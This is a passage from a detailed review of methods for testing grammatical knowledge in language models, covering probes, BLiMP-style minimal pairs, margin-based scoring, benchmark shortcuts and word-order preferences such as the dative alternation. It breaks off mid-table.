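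A harder problem is determining whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers train the probe after the model, so the probe's success does not show that the model uses that information in its own predictions. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on tasks that did or did not require a property such as verb tense. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

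To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an older Google model, and found no correlation between how well a probe recovered a property and how much that property mattered for predicting words. Small transformers that process sequences of nested brackets provide a cleaner case. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes recovered three facts about the nesting from these models, but erasing two of them had almost no effect on performance. Performance collapsed only when the researchers blocked access to the third, the most recent bracket still open.

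Other experiments have had the opposite result. Belinkov describes one in which researchers used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model then did better on subject–verb agreement. So a probe can find information that a model uses, but a high score doesn't prove that it has done so. The same caution applies to the finding by Graichen and colleagues that 85 per cent of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntactic information.

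### Training on scrambled sentences

The choice of training sentences matters too. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on other BLiMP sentences, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in base and chat versions. The probes scored 97 per cent on syntax, while the models scored 56.1 per cent when asked which sentence of a pair was better. Chat training barely changed the probe scores, which fits the idea that it leaves grammatical knowledge intact even when it disturbs sentence probabilities. But Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved probe scores on word forms and syntax in *Holmes*, a collection of 208 probing datasets.

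He et al. treat the probe score as a possible ground truth for a model's competence, but BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so a probe can learn their quirks. To check for shortcuts, they replaced each sentence's hidden state with random numbers. This control would detect a probe that memorises individual sentences, but not one that learns the templates.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by training on completely different material. They took 50,000 sentences from *Wall Street Journal* articles and old books, labelled them all grammatical, and made an ungrammatical version of nearly every one by one of three methods:

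- inserting one to five random words, as in "Democratization Analysts constructed agreed"
- deleting one to five words, which turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible"
- shuffling five neighbouring words, which turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?"

Some labels are wrong because some deletions leave an acceptable sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94 per cent of a sample of the altered sentences unacceptable.

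They trained a linear probe on the hidden state of each sentence's last token, usually the full stop, in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model they chose the layer where the probe worked best on held-out scrambled sentences, generally a middle layer. They compared the probe with log-probability per token. The table gives the approximate range across the six models. AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one.

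| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, single sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, single sentences (AUC) | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| BLiMP, pairs (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |

The probe did better on both kinds of test, although it was trained only on crudely damaged text and BLiMP's errors are subtle. Some of the biggest gains were on words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context, where pair accuracy rose from 67–72 per cent to 80–91. On ellipsis, however, the probe did worse in all six models, scoring 71–78 per cent against 82–89.

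A probe might detect that a sentence is odd in some way, rather than that it is ungrammatical. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their probe on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was much worse than sentence probability at identifying the more plausible sentence, as expected if it detects grammaticality.

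The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with sentence probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA. This would be expected if the probe tracked grammar, because sentence probability is poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are not paired. A second probe could predict much of a sentence's log-probability from the hidden states, but giving the first probe the log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance.

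The probe trained on English also worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. On single sentences, it matched or beat probability in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested this way. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability. Results on pairs were mixed. In every model, the probe did better in Chinese and probability did better in Dutch.

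Probes trained on one of the other languages transferred poorly, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60 in Llama 3.2 1B. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' training text and therefore their internal representations. But those probes were trained on existing benchmarks in each language, not on scrambled text, so the difference could also come from the probes' training data.

### A simpler probe with lower scores

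Li and Kim used an even simpler method, called mass-mean probing. They subtracted the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from the average hidden state of grammatical ones. The difference gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and a sentence is classified as grammatical if its hidden state, after centring, falls on the grammatical side along that direction.

Li and Kim applied this method to the last layer of 25 base models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained each probe on 1,600 sentences that linguists had used as examples in journal articles and a textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five points. The smallest model's probe succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the sets and Qwen3 14B's on 94.0 per cent.

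They then compared three scores:

1. The probe labels single sentences, using its fixed threshold.
2. The probe scores both sentences of a pair, and the higher score wins.
3. The sentence with the higher probability in the pair wins.

The probe with a fixed threshold generally did worse than comparing probabilities. When the probe also compared pairs, it scored up to 13.4 points lower than probability in small models. The gap narrowed as model size increased, and in some larger models the probe scored up to 6.9 points higher. The probe did better on some BLiMP sets in nearly all the models, and probability did better on others.

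Most of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, whose probe beat probability on pairs in all six of their models, disappears once the formats match. Their single-sentence result compares the probe with probability when neither can use pairs, whereas in Li and Kim's first comparison only probability can use them. When Wang and colleagues' figures are compared in the same uneven way, their probe's single-sentence AUC on BLiMP is lower than the pair accuracy of probability in four of the six models.

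AUC also comes out higher than accuracy at a fixed threshold. Under the bell curves used earlier to separate bias from sensitivity, the AUC of 0.76 that Wang and colleagues got for Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to labelling only about 69 per cent of single sentences correctly. In the five models where Li and Kim found the strongest signal, successful probes averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy in English. The two studies may therefore be measuring a signal of similar strength, though this is only a rough comparison because their training and test sentences differ.

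The two studies' results on pairs still differ. Li and Kim included many models far smaller than any in the other study, and their probes did worst on those. They also used a cruder classifier, far fewer training sentences, and the last layer instead of the best one. They chose the simple probe to see how much a single direction could recover, and they say that the choice of layer can substantially affect accuracy.

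Their other experiments make it less likely that the probes were only detecting probability. In one, they trained the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had only learned to detect high probability would have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In another, they probed both sentences in each pair at the word where the ungrammatical one goes wrong and at the word before it. The probes worked only at the later word. At the earlier word, both sentences could still have turned out grammatical.

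When Li and Kim tested English-trained probes in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese, performance fell only slightly in the two Llama models but sharply in Qwen3 4B and one of the OLMo models.

### Sentence trees do not predict test scores

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether probe scores can predict a model's performance on minimal pairs. They used probes to recover the structure of a sentence from the model's hidden states, not to judge whether the sentence is grammatical. Linguists can draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The farmer near the clerks knows many people", for example, the tree links "farmer" to "knows", although "clerks" is closer to the verb. A probe's score is the share of links it gets right.

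Researchers trained three kinds of tree probe on each of 32 models and tried to predict the models' accuracy on BLiMP from the probes' scores. None of the three kinds had scores with a statistically significant relationship to overall accuracy. Scores from the structural probe, the best-known kind, accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models.

Among the individual areas of grammar, only agreement between words like "themselves" and what they refer to gave a significant result, and only with two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this result means much, because a control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. That probe was trained to recover how similar words are in meaning, which has nothing to do with sentence structure.

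The study also looked at individual sentences in four of the hardest BLiMP sets. If a model uses the link between subject and verb to choose the verb form, it should tend to get a pair right when the probe finds that link. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time in most models, about as often as two unrelated tests would if each succeeded half the time.

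Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests such as minimal pairs remain the gold standard. Their results are strong evidence against using tree scores as a substitute for BLiMP, but weaker evidence about grammaticality probes. "The farmer near the clerks know many people" has the same links as the correct version, so a model could represent the tree perfectly and still prefer the wrong verb. There was also little variation in the models' overall BLiMP scores for any probe to predict. Because the researchers did not alter the hidden states, they could not test whether the models used the trees.

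### Is sentence probability an incomplete readout?

Li and Kim argue that some distinctions in the hidden states do not reach the model's output probabilities, so relying on probability alone may underestimate what a model represents. The BLiMP sets on which the probe does better in nearly every model support this conclusion.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because researchers train it on labelled examples of what it should detect. Sentence probability involves no such training and also reflects meaning and word frequency. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning to ignore information irrelevant to grammar. Probability also picks up some things that probes miss, as it did with ellipsis, so a low probe score is no better evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge than a low score on a probability-based test.

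It is also unclear why a model would mark whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The hidden state at a full stop helps to predict what comes after the sentence, whereas the sentence's own probability depends only on the tokens up to that point. Li and Kim point to a hypothesis that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because each kind tends to appear with others like it. Errors might cluster in the same way, with one ungrammatical sentence making another more likely. Nobody knows yet whether they do, but Li and Kim note that researchers could check this in models with public training data.

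For some rules, there is evidence that the information does affect predictions. Li and Kim cite Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, among others, as showing that a small number of units are responsible for the models' preference for grammatical sentences. But neither Li and Kim nor Wang and colleagues tested whether removing the grammaticality signal found by their own probes made the model's predictions worse. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in English, Chinese and German, found that information can be present in the hidden states without showing in the output. It warns against taking a high probe score as evidence that a model would use the information under all conditions.

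## What does a right-or-wrong score on sentence pairs leave out?

Most of the probability tests described so far score a model by the percentage of pairs it gets right. That makes models easy to compare, but it discards information and can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Margins and averages

Suppose a model gives "Every child has studied" a log-probability 10 units above that of "Every child have studied", and gives "The key to the cabinets is rusty" a log-probability 0.1 units above that of the version with "are". The grammatical sentence is about 22,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one in the first pair, but only about 1.1 times as probable in the second. A right-or-wrong score gives each pair one point. If the smaller margin fell from 0.1 to −0.1, the model would lose a point even though its probabilities had barely changed.

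In Chen and Jumelet's study, the pairs that models got wrong after post-training tended to have had small margins beforehand.

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, report the average margin beside the usual accuracy. For N pairs, each with a good sentence s⁺ and a bad one s⁻:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[P(s⁺) > P(s⁻)]

Average margin = (1/N) × Σ (ln P(s⁺) − ln P(s⁻))

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Jumelet and colleagues also looked for properties of a pair that predict its margin. In the two best models, margins were larger for agreement in person ("I am", "you are") than for agreement in number or gender. Margins were smaller when a noun with the wrong number or gender stood between subject and verb, and in sentences to which the model assigned a low probability overall. A greater distance between subject and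 verb did not reduce them.

Margins were also smaller when the correct verb form took up more tokens than the wrong one. Token count has nothing to do with grammar, so a margin reflects more than how well a model knows a rule. Average margins can also mislead. On rare words, the post-trained Gemma 4 31B's average margin held steady while its accuracy fell sharply.

A percentage over many pairs also does not show which rules a model fails. A model that gets 80 per cent of pairs right on each of ten rules has the same overall score as one that is always right on eight and always wrong on two. In *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words of Romanian video captions scored about 72 per cent overall, but its scores ranged from 82.6 per cent on verb mood to 58.5 on binding (guessing would give 50). Graichen and colleagues found a similar split in published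 BLiMP results, with median scores above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement but below 75 for binding, quantifiers and several other areas. BLiMP's overall score weights its sets equally, so high scores on easy rules can offset low scores on hard ones.

### How a test can be too easy

BLiMP's pairs come from templates, so the thousand pairs in a set share nearly the same structure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser, Yang and Kodner examined the consequences in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). Four of BLiMP's six sets on subject–verb agreement put the verb right next to its subject. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is still the first noun in the sentence. A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would get all six sets right, but it would also write ungrammatical sentences such as "The farmer's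 dogs barks".

The vocabulary tested can be just as narrow. According to *BLiMPPI* (2026), all 7,000 BLiMP pairs on words that need a negative or similar context test only "ever", so a high score on them is no evidence about "any" or "yet".

To see how far such shortcuts could go, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each set in BLiMP that ignored sentence structure. Their rules averaged 84.35 per cent accuracy, more than GPT-2's 81.5. They did the same for Zorro, a test modelled on BLiMP that uses words young children know, and averaged 93.97 per cent. One rule solves a whole Zorro set by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the".

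These results prove that a model could pass without grammar, but not that any model does. The researchers knew the correct answers when they wrote the rules, while a language model learns from ordinary text, where nothing would lead it to learn a rule about third-last words. Matching the verb to the first noun is a more serious worry, because that rule works for most simple English sentences and a model could easily learn it.

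They also compared BabyBERTa, a small model trained on about 5 million words of speech to children, with two models that only counted five-item sequences, one of words and the other of parts of speech, such as noun and verb. At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets, and on 21 or 23 of BLiMP's 67 (the paper's text and table differ). On average, though, BabyBERTa scored 78.91 per cent on Zorro, compared with 63.44 for the word model and 57.59 for the parts-of-speech model.

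The paper also counts a pair as solved if either simple model gets it right, which gives 83.43 per cent on Zorro. Two models guessing at random would reach 75 per cent by this method, and two models with the scores above would reach about 84 per cent if their errors were unrelated. The figure therefore adds little to the case that simple models can match BabyBERTa.

BLiMP-RO provides a cleaner comparison because Popa and colleagues trained all the models on the same texts, which ranged from 1 to 10 million words. On the pairs linguists wrote by hand, a model that counted three-word sequences scored 55 to 62 per cent. GPT-2 scored 65 to 73, and GPT-BERT, a design that also learns to fill in missing words, scored 70 to 77. Both neural models outscored the counting model on every training text, though GPT-2 led by only three points on one. Small neural models evidently learn something that short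 word sequences do not provide.

How much grammar a language model appears to learn depends on the test. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared published results for models trained on at most 100 million words. GPT-BERT scored 81 per cent on BLiMP when trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent when trained on 100 million. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65 per cent on PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions that linguists cite as hard to learn from what children hear. Part of that gap comes from the model, since GPT-2 scored only 75 per cent on BLiMP even with 100 million words. But GPT-2 was barely above chance on PoSH-Bench's question-formation pairs, and BLiMP's total score would not reveal that failure.

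Using language models to check the pairs can also make a test easier. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had three commercial models judge English and Quebec French pairs that people had already judged. In their main filter, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each sentence from 1 to 5, and they kept a pair only if the good sentence got the higher rating. They then scored ten open models by sentence probability.

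Among pairs where most people had chosen the intended sentence, the open models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter discarded than on those it kept. Filtering raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, but people had failed to support the intended answer in only 85 of them. Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the ten models, but it distorted the absolute scores and made it harder to see where models fail and people do not.

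### Sentences written by linguists

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues recommend a more varied collection, LI-Adger, which takes its examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger. For each of its 519 sentence types, linguists wrote eight sentences by hand that were meant to be plausible. People have rated the sentences on a continuous scale, so researchers can see how large a difference people perceive between them.

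In some pairs, people rate the two sentences almost equally. The collection marks "Sarah accurately counted the change" as the ungrammatical partner of "Sarah counted the change accurately", but people gave them 1.21 and 1.23 in standardised units, where 0 is an average rating. For "John tried himself to win" and "John tried to win", the ratings were −0.87 and 1.45. A right-or-wrong score counts both pairs equally, and a model has to favour one sentence in each.

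On 2,391 pairs from this collection, every model fell further short of people than it did on BLiMP. A model that counted three-word sequences did about as well as the BabyBERTa models when scored with SLOR, and came close to a RoBERTa model trained on 10 million words. However, the three-word model had learned from 100 million words, which gave it an advantage.

The researchers then checked how consistently people and models scored sentences of the same type. The eight sentences of a type share a structure, so a judge who considers only grammar should score them alike. People's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type on average, and the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554.

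Hu and colleagues reply that tests with loosely matched pairs, such as those in this paper, risk underestimating what models know. They argue that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar. This is a strong objection to the consistency check, because the eight sentences of a type use different words and so have different messages, and even a model with perfect grammar would give them different probabilities.

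It is harder to say how much of the low scores on pairs the reply explains. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues describe the pairs as matched in vocabulary, but the textbook part includes groups whose members differ in more than one respect, such as "Melissa seems that is happy", "It seems that Melissa is happy" and "Melissa seems to be happy". The mismatched apples-and-submarine pair that Hu and colleagues quote also comes from a collection that shares some sources with LI-Adger.

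A good test needs sentences that are nearly identical within each pair but very different from one pair to the next, so tighter matching would not answer the complaint about templates. Jumelet and colleagues try to meet both requirements by taking real sentences from annotated texts and changing one word. They keep at most 100 pairs per type of agreement in each language and choose them so that common subjects and verbs do not dominate.

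### One verb or every verb

*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) identified another reason the choice of verb matters in tests of subject–verb agreement. A test that compares "are" with "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" uses one verb to assess both whether the model applies the agreement rule regardless of the verb and whether it would produce a correct form when writing its own continuation. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and a single verb pair measures neither directly.

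Newman and colleagues therefore proposed two scores, both computed over a long list of verbs, L. For a context c, each verb has a correct form v⁺ and a wrong form v⁻:

Equally weighted score = (1/|L|) × Σ 1[P(v⁺ | c) > P(v⁻ | c)]

Model-weighted score = Σ P(v⁺ | c) / Σ (P(v⁺ | c) + P(v⁻ | c))

The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable, however rare the verb. The model-weighted score is the chance that the model would produce a correct form, given that it produces one of the forms on the list. Here is an example with three verbs and invented probabilities, after "The keys to the cabinet":

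| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form | Correct form more probable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | are, 0.300 | is, 0.050 | Yes |
| rust | rust, 0.002 | rusts, 0.004 | No |
| vanish | vanish, 0.001 | vanishes, 0.003 | No |

This model gets full marks on a test that uses only "be" and zero on one that uses only "vanish". The equally weighted score is 1/3, or 33 per cent. The model-weighted score is 0.303 / 0.360, or 84 per cent, because nearly all the probability goes to "are" and "is". The model would usually write a correct sentence here, but it has not learned a rule that covers every verb.

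Newman and colleagues started from 3,562 English verbs and kept those whose two forms were both single tokens, which left 980 to 1,265 verbs depending on the model. They tested GPT-2 XL and three models that fill in a missing word from the text on both sides. These are the results on BLiMP's agreement templates:

| Model | Original verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
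| BERT (uncased) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The equally weighted scores were lower than the original ones here and almost everywhere else, so testing only the few verbs in the templates had made the models look more systematic than they were. The last column measures a share of probability rather than a share of wins, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The verb lists also differ between models.

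The models did worst on verbs to which they assigned low probability in context, with scores up to 40 per cent lower. In sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, the cased BERT model had a 91 per cent chance of producing a correct form when any verb on the list was allowed. Restricting it to the most probable 60 per cent of its predictions raised this to 97 per cent.

The original verbs could also make a model look worse. In "The senators that the skater … are young", the test used "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". But the verbs it gave the highest probability there were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it got the agreement right on all of them.

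GPT-2's equally weighted scores may be too low because some of its apparent agreement errors are good English. GPT-2's predictions use only the words before the verb, so after "The officer", the form "experience" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming".

Later tests have pursued parts of the idea. FreqBLiMP, by White and Arase, varied how common the words were and found that accuracy fell only slightly overall on rare ones. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a word can be rare in English but likely in its context, and their models were also much newer. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the correct form must beat two wrong forms. It also notes that such comparisons ignore which word the model gives the highest probability overall.

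### Parasitic gaps and the choice of comparison

Even with the model and the construction fixed, the verdict can depend on which probabilities a researcher compares. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, showed this with a rare kind of English sentence:

- The investigators know who the story about is likely to damage severely.

In "who the story about is likely to damage severely", "who" is understood in two places, after "about" and after "damage". Linguists call the gap after "about" parasitic because it is grammatical only when the gap after "damage" is also there. Filling that second gap, as in "who the story about is likely to damage the campaign severely", makes the sentence ungrammatical. Children rarely hear such sentences, so linguists cite them in the debate over whether grammar is inborn.

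In 2024, Lan, Chemla and Katzir used two tests. In the first, a sentence with the later gap should be less surprising to a model than one in which a noun or pronoun fills it. In the second, that difference should be larger after "who" than after "that", which statisticians call a difference in differences. Pistotti and colleagues wrote new sentences with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5, kept 33 sets, and applied both tests to GPT-2.

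| Test | GPT-2 on the 2024 sentences | GPT-2 on the new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gap less surprising than filled gap | 5.6% | 51.5% |
| Preference stronger after "who" | 68.8% | 87.9% |

One 2024 item shows why the scores in the first row are so low. After "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother", the test compares "you", which fills the gap, with "soon", which leaves it open. The surprisal (negative base-2 log probability) was 4.14 bits for "you" and 22.98 bits for "soon". The version with the gap scored worse by 18.84 bits, probably in large part because "you" is a much more common word.

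The other test tries to cancel this by subtracting the same difference in a sentence with "that". In "I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother", the gap was 17.57 bits less probable than the alternative without a gap. GPT-2 therefore failed this item on both tests, since its preference for the gap was weaker after "who" than after "that", when it should have been stronger.

Pistotti and colleagues prefer to change only "who" to "that" and measure the surprisal of identical words later in the sentence. Word frequency then cancels out, as it does in a good minimal pair. When the later gap was open, "who" lowered the surprisal of the words after it, by 2.61 bits if the earlier gap was also open and by 3.50 bits if it was filled. When the later gap was filled, "who" raised the surprisal of the words filling it, by 4.22 bits if the earlier gap was also filled and by 1.32 bits if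 it was open.

The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how gaps work, even in these complex sentences. But most of the evidence concerns the general rule that "who" needs a gap and a gap needs a word like "who". The last result is the most specific to parasitic gaps. In that test, "who" already had a gap to fill, after "about", yet its presence still made "the campaign" more surprising. That effect was the smallest, and they had made no prediction about it. All four results are averages over 33 sets of sentences, so they do not show how many sets GPT-2 got right.

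### Keeping the whole curve

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, proposes a way to record more than a winner. The researcher asks the model to rate something on a scale, such as 1 to 5, but does not let it write an answer. Instead, the researcher reads the surprisal of every possible rating. Plotted along the scale, these values form a surprisal curve, and its lowest point is the model's preferred rating. The entropy of the ratings, which is their average surprisal, measures how uncertain the model is:

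H = −Σ P(a) × log P(a)

Suppose a model rates two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. It assigns the five ratings probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.90 and 0.05 for the first sentence, and 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20 for the second. The most probable rating is 4 for both. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.44 for the first sentence and 1.60 for the second, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five options. The model strongly favors one rating for the first sentence but spreads its probability almost evenly across all five for the second.

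Katz tried the method on tasks such as spotting figurative language and causal statements, not on grammar. The curves generally had clear low points near the expected ratings, and entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items. For grammar, the method would still depend on asking the model for a judgement, with the problems that brings.

Entropy adds nothing to the margin for an ordinary minimal pair, because with only two options the margin determines the entropy. A margin of 0.1 means a split of about 52 to 48 between the sentences and an entropy near the maximum, while a margin of 10 means an entropy close to zero. Researchers who score sentence pairs by probability already have the margins and could publish them for every pair.

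## Which grammatical choices does a test of well-formedness miss?

A well-formedness test misses functional choices that speakers make constantly, such as the one between "the dog" and "a dog", because both forms are grammatical. The better form depends on what the listener already knows, what has come up in the conversation and what the speaker wants to stress. A model could make all these choices badly without writing an ungrammatical sentence.

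### Five choices in context

These short exchanges, which are invented, show the main kinds.

| Choice | What came before | Fits well | Grammatical, but fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" or "a" | "Did the dog or the cat do this?" | "The dog did." | "A dog did." |
| Two ways to say who received what | "Who has the book now?" | "I gave the book to Mary." | "I gave Mary the book." |
| Active or passive | "What happened to the window?" | "The window was broken by a ball." | "A ball broke the window." |
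| Order of phrases | "Who did you go to the mall with?" | "I went to the mall with my sister." | "I went with my sister to the mall." |
| Pronoun or full noun | "Anna came in late." | "She had missed the bus." | "Anna had missed the bus." |

The sentences in the last column would all be fine in another context. For instance, "I gave Mary the book" is a good answer to "What did you give Mary?" English speakers tend to put what the listener already knows first and new information last, and to use short forms for things they have just mentioned.

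Context also constrains some of these choices more than others. "A dog did" would puzzle the person who asked, because it seems to refer to a third animal, but few people would notice anything odd about "A ball broke the window".

### Scoring a choice that people split 70 to 30

Suppose 100 people read the same conversation and complete its last sentence. Seventy write "gave the book to Mary" and thirty write "gave Mary the book". Both are correct, so we can judge a model only by how closely it matches that 70/30 split.

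A model's margin between the two forms can be turned into a probability for the first one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

A 70 to 30 split corresponds to a margin of 0.85. The table compares four imaginary models with the 100 people. The last column is the average log-probability each model gives to the answers people wrote, where closer to zero is better.

| Model | Probability of "gave the book to Mary" | Margin | Right-or-wrong score | Distance from people | Log-probability of people's answers |
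|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 3.91 | 1 | 0.28 | −1.19 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | −0.61 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.19 | −0.69 |
| D | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.70 |

The right-or-wrong score gives A, B and C the same mark and fails D, although D is almost identical to C. The last two columns rank B first and A last. A margin of 3.91 was a good result for "The moon emerges" against "The moon emerge", but here it means the model treats a form that 30 per cent of people use as very rare.

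Comparing a model's single pick with individual people's choices can give a higher score to a model that behaves less like people. If 70 per cent of people choose one form and 30 per cent choose the other, a model that always picks the majority form agrees with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time. A model that picks each form as often as people do agrees only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

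A model's probability also has to be compared with the human rate in the same context. If seven of ten conversations call for "gave the book to Mary" and three for "gave Mary the book", with nearly everybody agreeing in each one, a model that gives the first form a probability of 0.7 in all ten matches the overall rate, but its predictions don't reflect the differences between conversations.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, measured the difference between picking the form people prefer and matching how often they use it. They took 75 pairs like "men and women" in each of eight languages. Both orders are grammatical, but people usually prefer one. They counted both orders in large collections of web text, then scored them with six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

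Averaged over the languages, the models favoured the more common order for 73 to 79 per cent of the items, depending on the model, but their probabilities differed from the rates in the web text by an average of 19 to 24 percentage points. Similar accuracy on the order could come with different errors in probability. Llama 3.1 8B was right about the order 81 per cent of the time in both English and Turkish, but its probabilities were off by 16 points in English and 20 in Turkish. The models did best in Chinese, partly because one order is so dominant there that a model can do well just by identifying it.

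Some of the error may come from the lead-ins that Yang and colleagues placed before each phrase, such as "The more common way to say it is:" and "People always say:". If people say "men and women" 70 per cent of the time, a well-informed model should still give it nearly all the probability after the first of these. So the figures are better evidence that a model can get the direction of a preference right and its strength wrong than of how badly the models misjudge strength.

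Yang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the strength of a preference from the hidden states of Qwen3 4B, and its predictions correlated with the real strengths at up to 0.58. When they pushed the hidden states along the direction the probe had found, the model's order preferences changed. This goes a step beyond the probing studies of grammaticality that did not intervene on the model. However, the changes they describe are mostly weaker preferences, whichever way they pushed, and general disruption of the model could also cause that.

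### "Gave Mary the book" or "gave the book to Mary"

Linguists call this choice the dative alternation. Length strongly influences it, since people prefer to put the shorter phrase first. "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" is much better than "She gave the boy who signed up for class it".

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained small models from scratch on about 88 million words so they could control which datives the models saw. They measured a model's preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two versions of a sentence, each divided by its length because one version has an extra "to". They took human preferences from an earlier study's ratings of thousands of sentence pairs.

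The model's average preference for each verb correlated with the human average at 0.50 across 155 verbs. GPT-2, which had far more training text, reached 0.59. Both correlations are moderate. Because they compare averages, they show whether a model knows which verbs lean towards which form, but not whether it would choose the right form in a particular sentence.

On 2,000 other pairs that Yao and colleagues built from real sentences, the model's preference for the order in "gave Mary the book" fell as the recipient got longer relative to the thing given (correlation −0.43). The effect of the recipient being a living thing varied by verb and was not reliable overall.

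They then changed the training text to find out where the preference for short phrases came from.

| Datives in the training text | Correlation between length and preference |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Every dative present in both forms | −0.33 |
| No datives | −0.24 |
| No verbs followed by two phrases of any kind | −0.22 |
| Every dative switched to the other form | 0.03 |

The preference persisted at about half strength in models that had seen essentially no datives. To test whether it came from the rest of English, Yao and colleagues reordered every sentence in the text with no two-phrase verbs, so that shorter phrases consistently came first in some versions and last in others. Models trained on the short-first text preferred short-first datives. The preference faded as the training text became more long-first, and it reversed when the text also put the main word of each phrase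 at the end. So a model can learn part of this preference from how the language orders phrases in general.

None of the test sentences had any conversation before it. Phrase length carries some information about context, because speakers usually refer to things they have already mentioned with short words such as "it" or "her". But a model could learn to put short phrases first without tracking what has been mentioned, and a test on isolated sentences could not distinguish it from a model that does track this.

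### The order of phrases

The same habit affects where speakers put other phrases after a verb. "I met the man at the park" is the normal order, but a long object can move to the end, as in "I met at the park the tall man selling water to marathon runners". *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?* (Futrell and Levy, 2018) tested this on recurrent networks, the kind of language model that came before transformers. The networks had the same bias as people, but it was weaker in all of them than in the human ratings.

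Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, repeated the comparison with twelve models and four kinds of choice. They had 126 native speakers each rate 25 of 500 sentence pairs on a scale from 1 (the first sentence sounds far more natural) to 7 (the second does), and correlated the average ratings with the models' margins. The table averages their results for three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, each in a base and a post-trained version.

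| Choice | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
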